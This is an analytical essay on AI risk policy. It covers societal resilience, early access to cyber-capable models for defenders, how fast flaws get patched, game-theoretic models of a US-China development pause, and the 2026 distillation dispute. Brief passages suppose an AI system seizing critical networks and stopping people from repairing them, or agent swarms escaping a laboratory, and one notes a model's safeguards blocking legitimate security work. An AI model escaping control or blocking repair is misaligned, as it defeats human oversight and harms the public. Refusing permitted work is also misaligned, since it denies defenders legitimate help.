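*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) separates two ways of reducing the harm from AI. The first changes which capabilities exist and who gets them, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests or releasing it in stages. The second, adaptation, takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes the rest of society. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

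In their framework, AI harm happens in five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation can reduce the damage at the last three steps.

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, for instance through a credible threat of punishment.
- Defence makes it less likely that the use succeeds.
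- Remedy limits the impact once the initial harm has happened.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society can identify each new risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. A society can fail at any of these steps. For example, people understood the dangers of smoking decades before governments did much about them.

### An attack on a hospital

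Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model that is good at hacking and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The initial harm is the network outage, and the impact is that surgeons cancel operations and some patients die.

Police in different countries can help avoid an attack by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups, because a group that expects to be caught may not try. Defence is mostly the work of software makers and the hospital's staff. The makers can use AI to find the flaw before attackers do and publish a patch (an update that repairs it), which the hospital then has to install. The hospital can also require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends both because they improve security even when a patch arrives late. If the attack still succeeds, backup power, a rehearsed plan for restarting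 systems and a compensation scheme can limit the harm.

Each layer makes up for gaps in the others. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), an espionage group with suspected links to China had been exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, since at least early September. Broadcom, which owns VMware, released a fix more than two months later. Faster patching could not have protected the victims before then, but better monitoring or a recovery plan might have.

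### Many defences or one chokepoint

Resilience spreads defences across society, so it avoids the single chokepoint that Kapoor and Narayanan criticise in nonproliferation. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the early internet as an example, when self-copying programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating their testing and getting better at patching, and governments did not restrict access to computers. These measures worked wherever an attack came from.

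Several defences are less brittle than a single strong one. Suppose an organisation has five independent defences that each stop half of all attacks. About 3 percent of attacks get through all five, and about 6 percent get through if one defence fails. A single control that stops 97 percent of attacks works equally well until it fails, and then every attack gets through.

Real defences are less independent than that, because one flaw in shared software can open several layers at once. Attackers can also choose the weakest organisation, so distributed defences protect a country as a whole better than they protect its least prepared hospital. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) recalls a worry from the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks that businesses on a shared network might not invest in protection if a careless partner could still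 pass damage on to them. The proposed answer was for businesses to act together.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the alternative on grounds of freedom. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses the usual democratic process. Requiring a licence to release a model could do all three. They add that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. However, much of its cost falls on the hospitals, schools and utilities that attackers target.

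### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that managing AI incidents well can put a country ahead, though advocates of racing could accept all this and still treat safety as something that slows a country down. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices are. If AI agents cause frequent accidents, the first country to build advanced AI will start to benefit early but will also start to suffer harm from accidents. The country that does best over time will be the one whose benefits most exceed that harm.

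Jackson illustrates this with a winner and a runner-up whose accident costs are 5 percent lower because it handles incidents better. If, to use made-up figures, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the winner 90, the winner gains a net 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. A runner-up that starts seven months later overtakes the winner's cumulative total about 23 months after the winner began. If accidents instead cost the winner 105, the winner loses 5 a year while the runner-up gains 0.25, so the runner-up is ahead from the start.

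The result depends on how costly the accidents are. If they cost the winner only 20 a year, the winner keeps 80 and the runner-up 81, so the runner-up needs about 47 years to make up the same seven months. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less when AI's benefits far exceed its costs. The 5 percent is also hypothetical, and the example holds both countries' costs constant. If the winner's AI helped it build better AI, as in Sytsma's simulations of self-reinforcing leads, its benefits would keep growing and a small saving on accidents might never close the gap.

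Even so, many of Jackson's measures help the leader as well as the follower. Firms can cap how many actions an AI agent may take in an hour, so that a faulty agent does not place thousands of orders. Power companies can keep the ability to run the grid by hand. Data centres can learn to shut off one misbehaving customer without shutting off the others. These measures also work before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent acting alone caused the incident, which can take a long time to find out.

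### Early access for defenders

Frontier models' head start over open models can help defenders. Bernardi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the balance would shift towards defence if the strongest models found and repaired flaws faster than widely available models could exploit them. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). Anthropic at first required partners to keep confidentiality, but a month later it let them publish the flaws they found (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*).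 On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

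OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access to the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that block many security questions. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work. On a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent with its filters on and 2 percent through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent through Daybreak Red. These figures do not measure the quality of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine, and says Google has fixed the vulnerability. In August, OpenAI was still working with others to repair more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system.

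GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, followed in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company would open the most advanced security work first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. The staggered release frustrated users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. That promise may not cover the hacking abilities, because OpenAI plans to widen advanced access through vetted programmes. People outside those programmes may therefore first get such abilities from another developer. At launch, Astra's safeguards could also block legitimate security work. During one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was still reporting to the software's maintainers on 1 September.

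The length of these head starts is uncertain. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, the first partners will have had a lead of 8 to 14 months over the earliest attackers to use an equivalent model, and the June partners 6 to 12. The lead may be shorter. By October, six months after Glasswing began, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build attacks from end to end. However, its American testers did not say that it equalled Mythos Preview.

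### Whether repairs can keep up

A few months is enough time for maintainers to patch one flaw and users to install the patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. Adding 45 days for users to install the patch brings the total to about two months. The AI Security Institute's shortest estimate of how far open models lag in hacking is four months, which is enough time to do this twice. However, the two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, and most flaws are still unpatched.

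Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the programme's totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
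| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and learned of about 100 repairs a month. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic reported no more. The situation is somewhat better than this, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every repair and many of the flaws are minor.

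Critics count far fewer repairs, but their comparison is too harsh. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought the comparison to a wider readership. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the larger figure covers every possible flaw Claude suggested, before anyone checked it, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 fixes are those in Anthropic's public list, which leaves out most of its findings. VulnCheck is also not neutral, because it sells information about software flaws.

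Some of VulnCheck's evidence is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanner and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to check. Each false report takes time away from real repairs. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings that duplicated someone else's rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck expected this, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else finds the flaw and fixes it. Those flaws may therefore already be fixed, though Anthropic gets no credit for them on its list. But if friendly researchers can find the same flaws within months, attackers probably can too.

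According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. They made this change because they had seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently.

Companies that repair their own code move faster than volunteers. In its first three weeks, a security tool that Anthropic sells to businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to help patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI says reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanning tool as fixed since March. Neither company says how serious these flaws were. Opus 4.7 was available to the public, so a defender with staff to do the repairs can fix many flaws without the strongest model.

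A patch also protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. The customary 45 days for installing updates may therefore be far too long. In November the American government gave its agencies three days to repair a flaw in OpenSSH that attackers were already using.

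Few organisations can do that for every flaw. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday. But attackers were known to be using only one of the 1,100, and about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued this year are on the American government's list of exploited flaws. An organisation short of staff can start with that list, though a flaw is added only after someone has used it.

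AI can also speed up repair. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches from AI agents before its engineers finish checking them. Those customers get protection sooner but risk a faulty update.

### What a short lead is worth to defenders

Early access for defenders is a partial exception to the premise that a lead is worth little if its holder cannot keep it. Defenders can use the lead to repair their software, and those repairs last after the lead is gone. Glasswing's partners had time to repair their software because Anthropic had the model first and did not publish it. If another developer had released an equally capable open model on the same day, defenders would have had no head start over attackers.

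This is a weaker reason to race than it seems. Defenders need time between the first private model with a dangerous ability and the first one that attackers can use. They can benefit from that time whichever country the private model comes from, but only if whoever is ahead chooses to help them. If a Chinese company built such a model first and shared its findings with the Linux Foundation, the repairs would protect American computers as well. But the Chinese government might keep the findings for its own hackers, and China's rivals could do the same with theirs.

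A longer lead also helps less when repairs are the bottleneck. At the autumn's pace, another month would add about 100 known repairs in Anthropic's open-source programme. Doubling the pace of repair over a six-month lead would add about 600, as many as six more months of lead would. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, doubling an advantage in computing power adds only about three months to the lead, so for this purpose spending on maintainers would probably achieve more than spending on chips.

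### What resilience cannot cover

The historical evidence for resilience comes from harms that societies survived and learned from. Internet worms were expensive, but people could rebuild the networks and then improve them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may be permanent even if they go unchecked only briefly. An AI system that took control of critical networks could also stop people from repairing them. Jackson deliberately sets aside extinction and global catastrophe, and says the case for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

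An engineered pandemic could fall between those extremes. Jackson expects resilience to be essential in its first phase, before other responses are ready, but notes that COVID-19 showed how hard it is to build such capacity at every level of society. Compensation and backup systems can undo much of the damage from a broken network, but deaths are irreversible. Withholding a capability or delaying its development matters more when the harm can't be undone, because a society may not get a second chance to adapt.

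Resilience also costs money that many organisations lack. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. By June it had admitted about 200 organisations as partners, and most countries had none. Poor countries still gain when a partner repairs software they use, because the patch for a free program usually costs nothing. They gain much less if nobody has time to install it or if their equipment is too old to repair. In November the security company SonicWall told customers to immediately replace one generation of its firewalls, the devices that guard a network's edge. A rural clinic would find that expense much harder to meet than a bank would.

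Governments could pay for much of this, but Kapoor and Narayanan find the American record underwhelming. Resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and local bodies to act on the agencies' warnings. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and many people find it satisfying that the burden falls on the companies that create the danger. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese AI plans both mention managing risk, but that neither treats resilience to AI incidents as a source of national advantage.

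Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that fail to invest in preparation to end up imposing the restrictions they hoped to avoid. After a serious attack on unprepared hospitals or power grids, nonproliferation would be one of the few measures a government could take quickly, even if open models had already made it ineffective.

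## Agreements between rivals when the gap is small

A country can build resilience by itself, but an agreement to develop AI more slowly, or to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists, needs a rival who will sign it and keep to it. Short leads may make rivals more willing to sign, but they leave each side less time to react if the other cheats.

### Why close rivals might sign

A country far ahead has little reason to limit itself, and a country far behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind. When the gap is only a few months, neither can count on winning a race, and both would give up about the same amount by stopping.

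The United States and China also fear some of the same things. An engineered virus would reach both countries no matter whose model helped make it, and so would an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in either one. Gan cites research on world politics which found that cooperation is easier when the shared stake is large and few parties are involved. The two countries have most of the world's advanced AI, so an agreement could start with them.

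Diffusion weakens that last point. If leads are short because followers can copy, developers in other countries can copy too, and a pause by two countries would let a third catch up. But its developers would have less and less to copy once the leaders stopped.

Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks with Beijing to go best when the United States is far ahead. A country that is far behind might lose hope of catching up and accept terms that an equal would refuse. But it might also see those terms as surrender and prefer to spend its money on trying to catch up.

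### The response window

In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months, which limits how much safety research it can do. Two countries can pause for longer if they do it together. The chance of catastrophe is 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36 months. If the second country's project stays dangerous after the first has finished, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause.

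The risk in an agreed pause is that one side secretly continues development. The other side's protection is its response window, the time it has to react. If the follower resumes development while the leader keeps to the pause, the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. If the follower needs twelve months to catch up and inspectors take ten to find the breach, the leader has two months to restart.

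Gan's main finding is that this window shrinks during a pause that both countries honour. The pause freezes their AI models, but they keep adding chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so after 24 months each country has 16 times as much as at the start, and its own research would run four times as fast if it resumed. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.74 after two years, although its models are just as far behind. Once the pause has lasted a year, inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would find it too late.

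### What it takes to deter a breach

Gan uses a game to work out when two governments would keep to a pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what advanced AI brings is worth another 4, which they split evenly unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Each country loses 0.8 if it develops AI and 0.2 if it pauses. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The other payoffs follow from the same formula.

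| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they could have had. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a breach in time can restart, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2.

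If p is the chance of discovery within the window, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average. That is less than 2.5 once p exceeds 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss two breaches out of three. A government might want more certainty, but cutting a cheat's chance of success from 68 to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that would cost more than three times what the agreement is worth.

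A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections. At Gan's prices, the required inspections cost each country 1.5 when the window falls to 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
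| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile. The AI Futures Project has proposed a far longer pause, from 2035 to 2040.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, so the date is only an illustration. The claim that the window shrinks is better supported, because it holds whenever computing power keeps growing during a pause. But the shrinking matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since the leader in Gan's model still finishes first after waiting out a 36-month pause.

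Even with monitoring that both would pay for, racing remains an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will.

### Terms that buy time

Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the price, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. At double the price, it is never worthwhile. Slow reactions also shorten cooperation considerably. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needs two, at month 10.9. Computing power that doubles every three months instead of six has about the same effect as a two-month delay.

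An agreement can also commit both countries to equal safety research. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same cut lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The follower would catch up as fast as before, but each country has more to lose by cheating, so it is willing to pay for more monitoring. The agreement can then work with a window of 5.44 months and last until month 25.5. This gain remains unless checking the safety research raises the price of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

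How long an agreement lasts also depends on how dangerous the governments think AI is, and greater fear does not always make it last longer. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Gan also tests the main scenario's 80 percent and the lower scenario's 28 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovers a breach would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28 percent, the benefit of cooperation is so small that the countries would pay for hardly any monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once.

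### Closer rivals, shorter windows

Rivals can be close in computing power, in capability or in what each expects to win, and each kind of closeness affects an agreement differently.

An agreement is harder to make work when the rivals have similar computing power. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even without copying anything. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices costs more than the agreement is worth. At half those prices, the rivals could at least begin an agreement, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

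The share of China's progress that is homegrown therefore also matters here. If copying supplies 81 percent of a follower's initial progress, as in Gan's main example, the agreement can last until month 18.9. At 61 percent it lasts until month 8, and at 41 percent only until month 2.5.

When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how long a lead must last to be decisive. If six months is enough, Gan's two countries can never agree. If it takes twelve, they can cooperate for about a year, and if it takes eighteen, for nearly two. If a brief lead is worth little, countries have less reason to race, and agreements between equals are also easier to keep. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive should expect such agreements to fail, unless monitoring is much cheaper than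 Gan assumes.

Agreements seem to last longer when rivals expect to do equally well in a race. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI's benefits if they race, and the agreement ends at month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9.

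A gap in computing power can make up for a small gap in capability. Gan calculates that, for an agreement to start, a follower that copies nothing must be 11.6 months behind if it has as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half and 4.9 if it has a quarter. With a sixteenth, which is roughly the Institute for Progress's estimate for China, the same formula gives a little over two months. China does copy, which would shorten the window, but the figures suggest that the United States and China are not yet too close for an agreement. They would be much nearer that point if China had as many chips as the United States.

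### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty to stop development could hold. Armed forces want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was doing so in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states. If one state came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system. They would disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

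States could spy on a company's messages and devices, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to deliberately keep this balance stable. They propose that rivals make clear what would provoke them, leave data centres unfortified and build them far from cities. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that neither side learns the other's secrets, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative.

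In Gan's game, a leader can answer a breach only by restarting and trying to stay ahead, and if its rival is close behind, it may not have enough time to do so. Sabotage, which the game leaves out, would give the leader more time by stopping the rival's progress, if the threat were believable.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr argues against a plan in which the United States and China would each be prepared to attack the other's AI sites. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Both countries would watch each other with near paranoia, and either could misread what it saw. Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because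 nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, while this plan relies on both being ready to do so.

Mazarr would have the two countries improve their intelligence gathering, avoid falling far behind, promise not to attack each other's AI projects and, above all, invest in resilience. Mazarr therefore wants to hide, disperse and harden data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable.

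Much of the disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment that would let one country dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could take over AI research entirely, and that even a tenfold speed-up would then fit a decade of progress into a year. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is far below that, and fits Mazarr's picture better for now. Mazarr concedes that leaders might still act because they believed the other side was about to leap ahead.

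A game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to both views. In it, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root finds that the incentive to compete grows when the game is repeated. But Gan expects repeated renewal to make agreement easier, so it is still unclear from these models whether dealing with the same rival repeatedly builds trust.

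### Whether arms control fits AI

Some critics reject the whole idea of limiting AI by treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do so in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written from an American point of view for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank.

- Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, but AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find nothing changed.
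- China would cheat. American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would shield its own companies, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements.
- China is behind, so it gains from anything that slows the leader down.

They conclude that Washington should deny China chips, software and talent, and go as fast as possible.

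The argument about counting is strong against rules on how people use AI. It is weaker against limits on training, which needs large numbers of chips in big data centres. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible chokepoint, and want controls to cover even chips already in use abroad. Governments would have to find those chips to enforce that, and inspectors would need to find them to check a treaty. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article that sets out this argument.)

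An agreement does have to survive attempts to cheat. Gan assumes that both countries will cheat if they benefit from it, and examines only whether inspections can remove that incentive. But Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are true and public. If China could dispute every finding, or the United States suspected inspectors of spying, each country would benefit much less from the same monitoring. Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in, which other researchers give as a reason why arms control is rare.

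A pause favours the follower only if the follower breaks it. If both sides keep to it, the capability gap stays the same and the follower loses the chance to learn from new American models.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

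Sceptics on both sides saw the other side's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants controls because it is behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its restrictions anyway.

Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September led the United States and China to agree to open a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

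An incident channel could be especially useful to nervous rivals with similar capabilities. If a swarm of AI agents broke out of an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing at once that nobody had sent it. Neither country would have to slow down, so neither would have to worry about the other cheating.

On 16 November, the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. They had already met in Beijing and Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

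The main result on AI concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

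The Chinese account was broader but no more specific. It promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

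None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump used the summit to reject "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Limiting each other or keeping capabilities from others

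Rivals can probably agree more easily to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists and criminals than to limit each other. A government that secretly breaks a mutual pause may gain a lead, but one that lets a terrorist group obtain a model good at designing viruses gains almost nothing and may be among the victims.

In Gan's game, if breaking the agreement were worth 2.6 instead of 3.2, a 6 percent chance of discovery would deter it, and the response window would need to be only a little over a month. Even rivals with equal computing power could manage that. The calculation is generous because it assumes the agreement is worth as much as a full pause. If the agreement were worth half as much, the window would have to be about four and a half months.

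The other models give similar results. Root finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and proliferation, to the contest between the United States and China can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about sabotage, but they all want the two countries to work together to keep AI-made biological weapons from terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly supported the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while building up their own arsenals.

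An agreement about third parties would still burden the two countries unequally. Its most important term would probably be a ban on publishing the weights of certain models, which would mostly bind Chinese companies, so Beijing might want something in return. Agreement would also be easier to reach on biology than on hacking, because governments themselves want hacking tools and may tolerate criminals who attack only their rivals.

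Such an agreement would not reduce the danger that a government or company loses control of its own AI. Only limits on what the United States and China themselves develop can do that, and those are the limits that need a long response window.

Short leads make it not only easier but also more necessary for rivals to cooperate over third parties. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so an American company that withholds a hacking capability gains little time unless Chinese developers withhold it too.

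## Which strategies support and which undermine one another

A government can race, withhold dangerous capabilities, build resilience and negotiate with rivals all at once, and one measure often serves several of these aims. But a measure that helps with one aim can make another harder to reach. The 2026 quarrel between the United States and China over distillation involved most of the conflicts between these aims.

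### The dispute over distillation

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. He said that copying let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that collecting answers from American models could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported the exchange in November, in an article carried by The Straits Times. Its account of the Chinese reply comes from an American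 official, and China's internet regulator did not comment.

Also in July, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that covert, industrial-scale distillation could lead to sanctions or being put on the Entity List if it amounted to theft. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on that list, which officials normally refuse. China's commerce ministry called the threats "typical AI hegemony", according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*. By mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese company on the list for distillation, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

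In September three American security agencies went further than Kratsios, writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that they also claimed the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The documents that Reuters reviewed support a weaker claim, that Chinese policy encourages distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories but does not tell companies to distil American models.

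The commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique developers everywhere use. It said that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese open models, and that Washington was applying double standards to protect its monopoly on computing power (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also objected to security agencies defending the commercial interests of individual companies (Global Times, *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). The ministry offered talks, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

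The governments disagree less about distillation itself than about how companies get access to the models. The American agencies call distillation legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. But the developers of those models published them for anyone to use, while Chinese distillers reached Claude through fraudulent accounts. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) therefore wants Washington to punish the fraud and leave distillation alone. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

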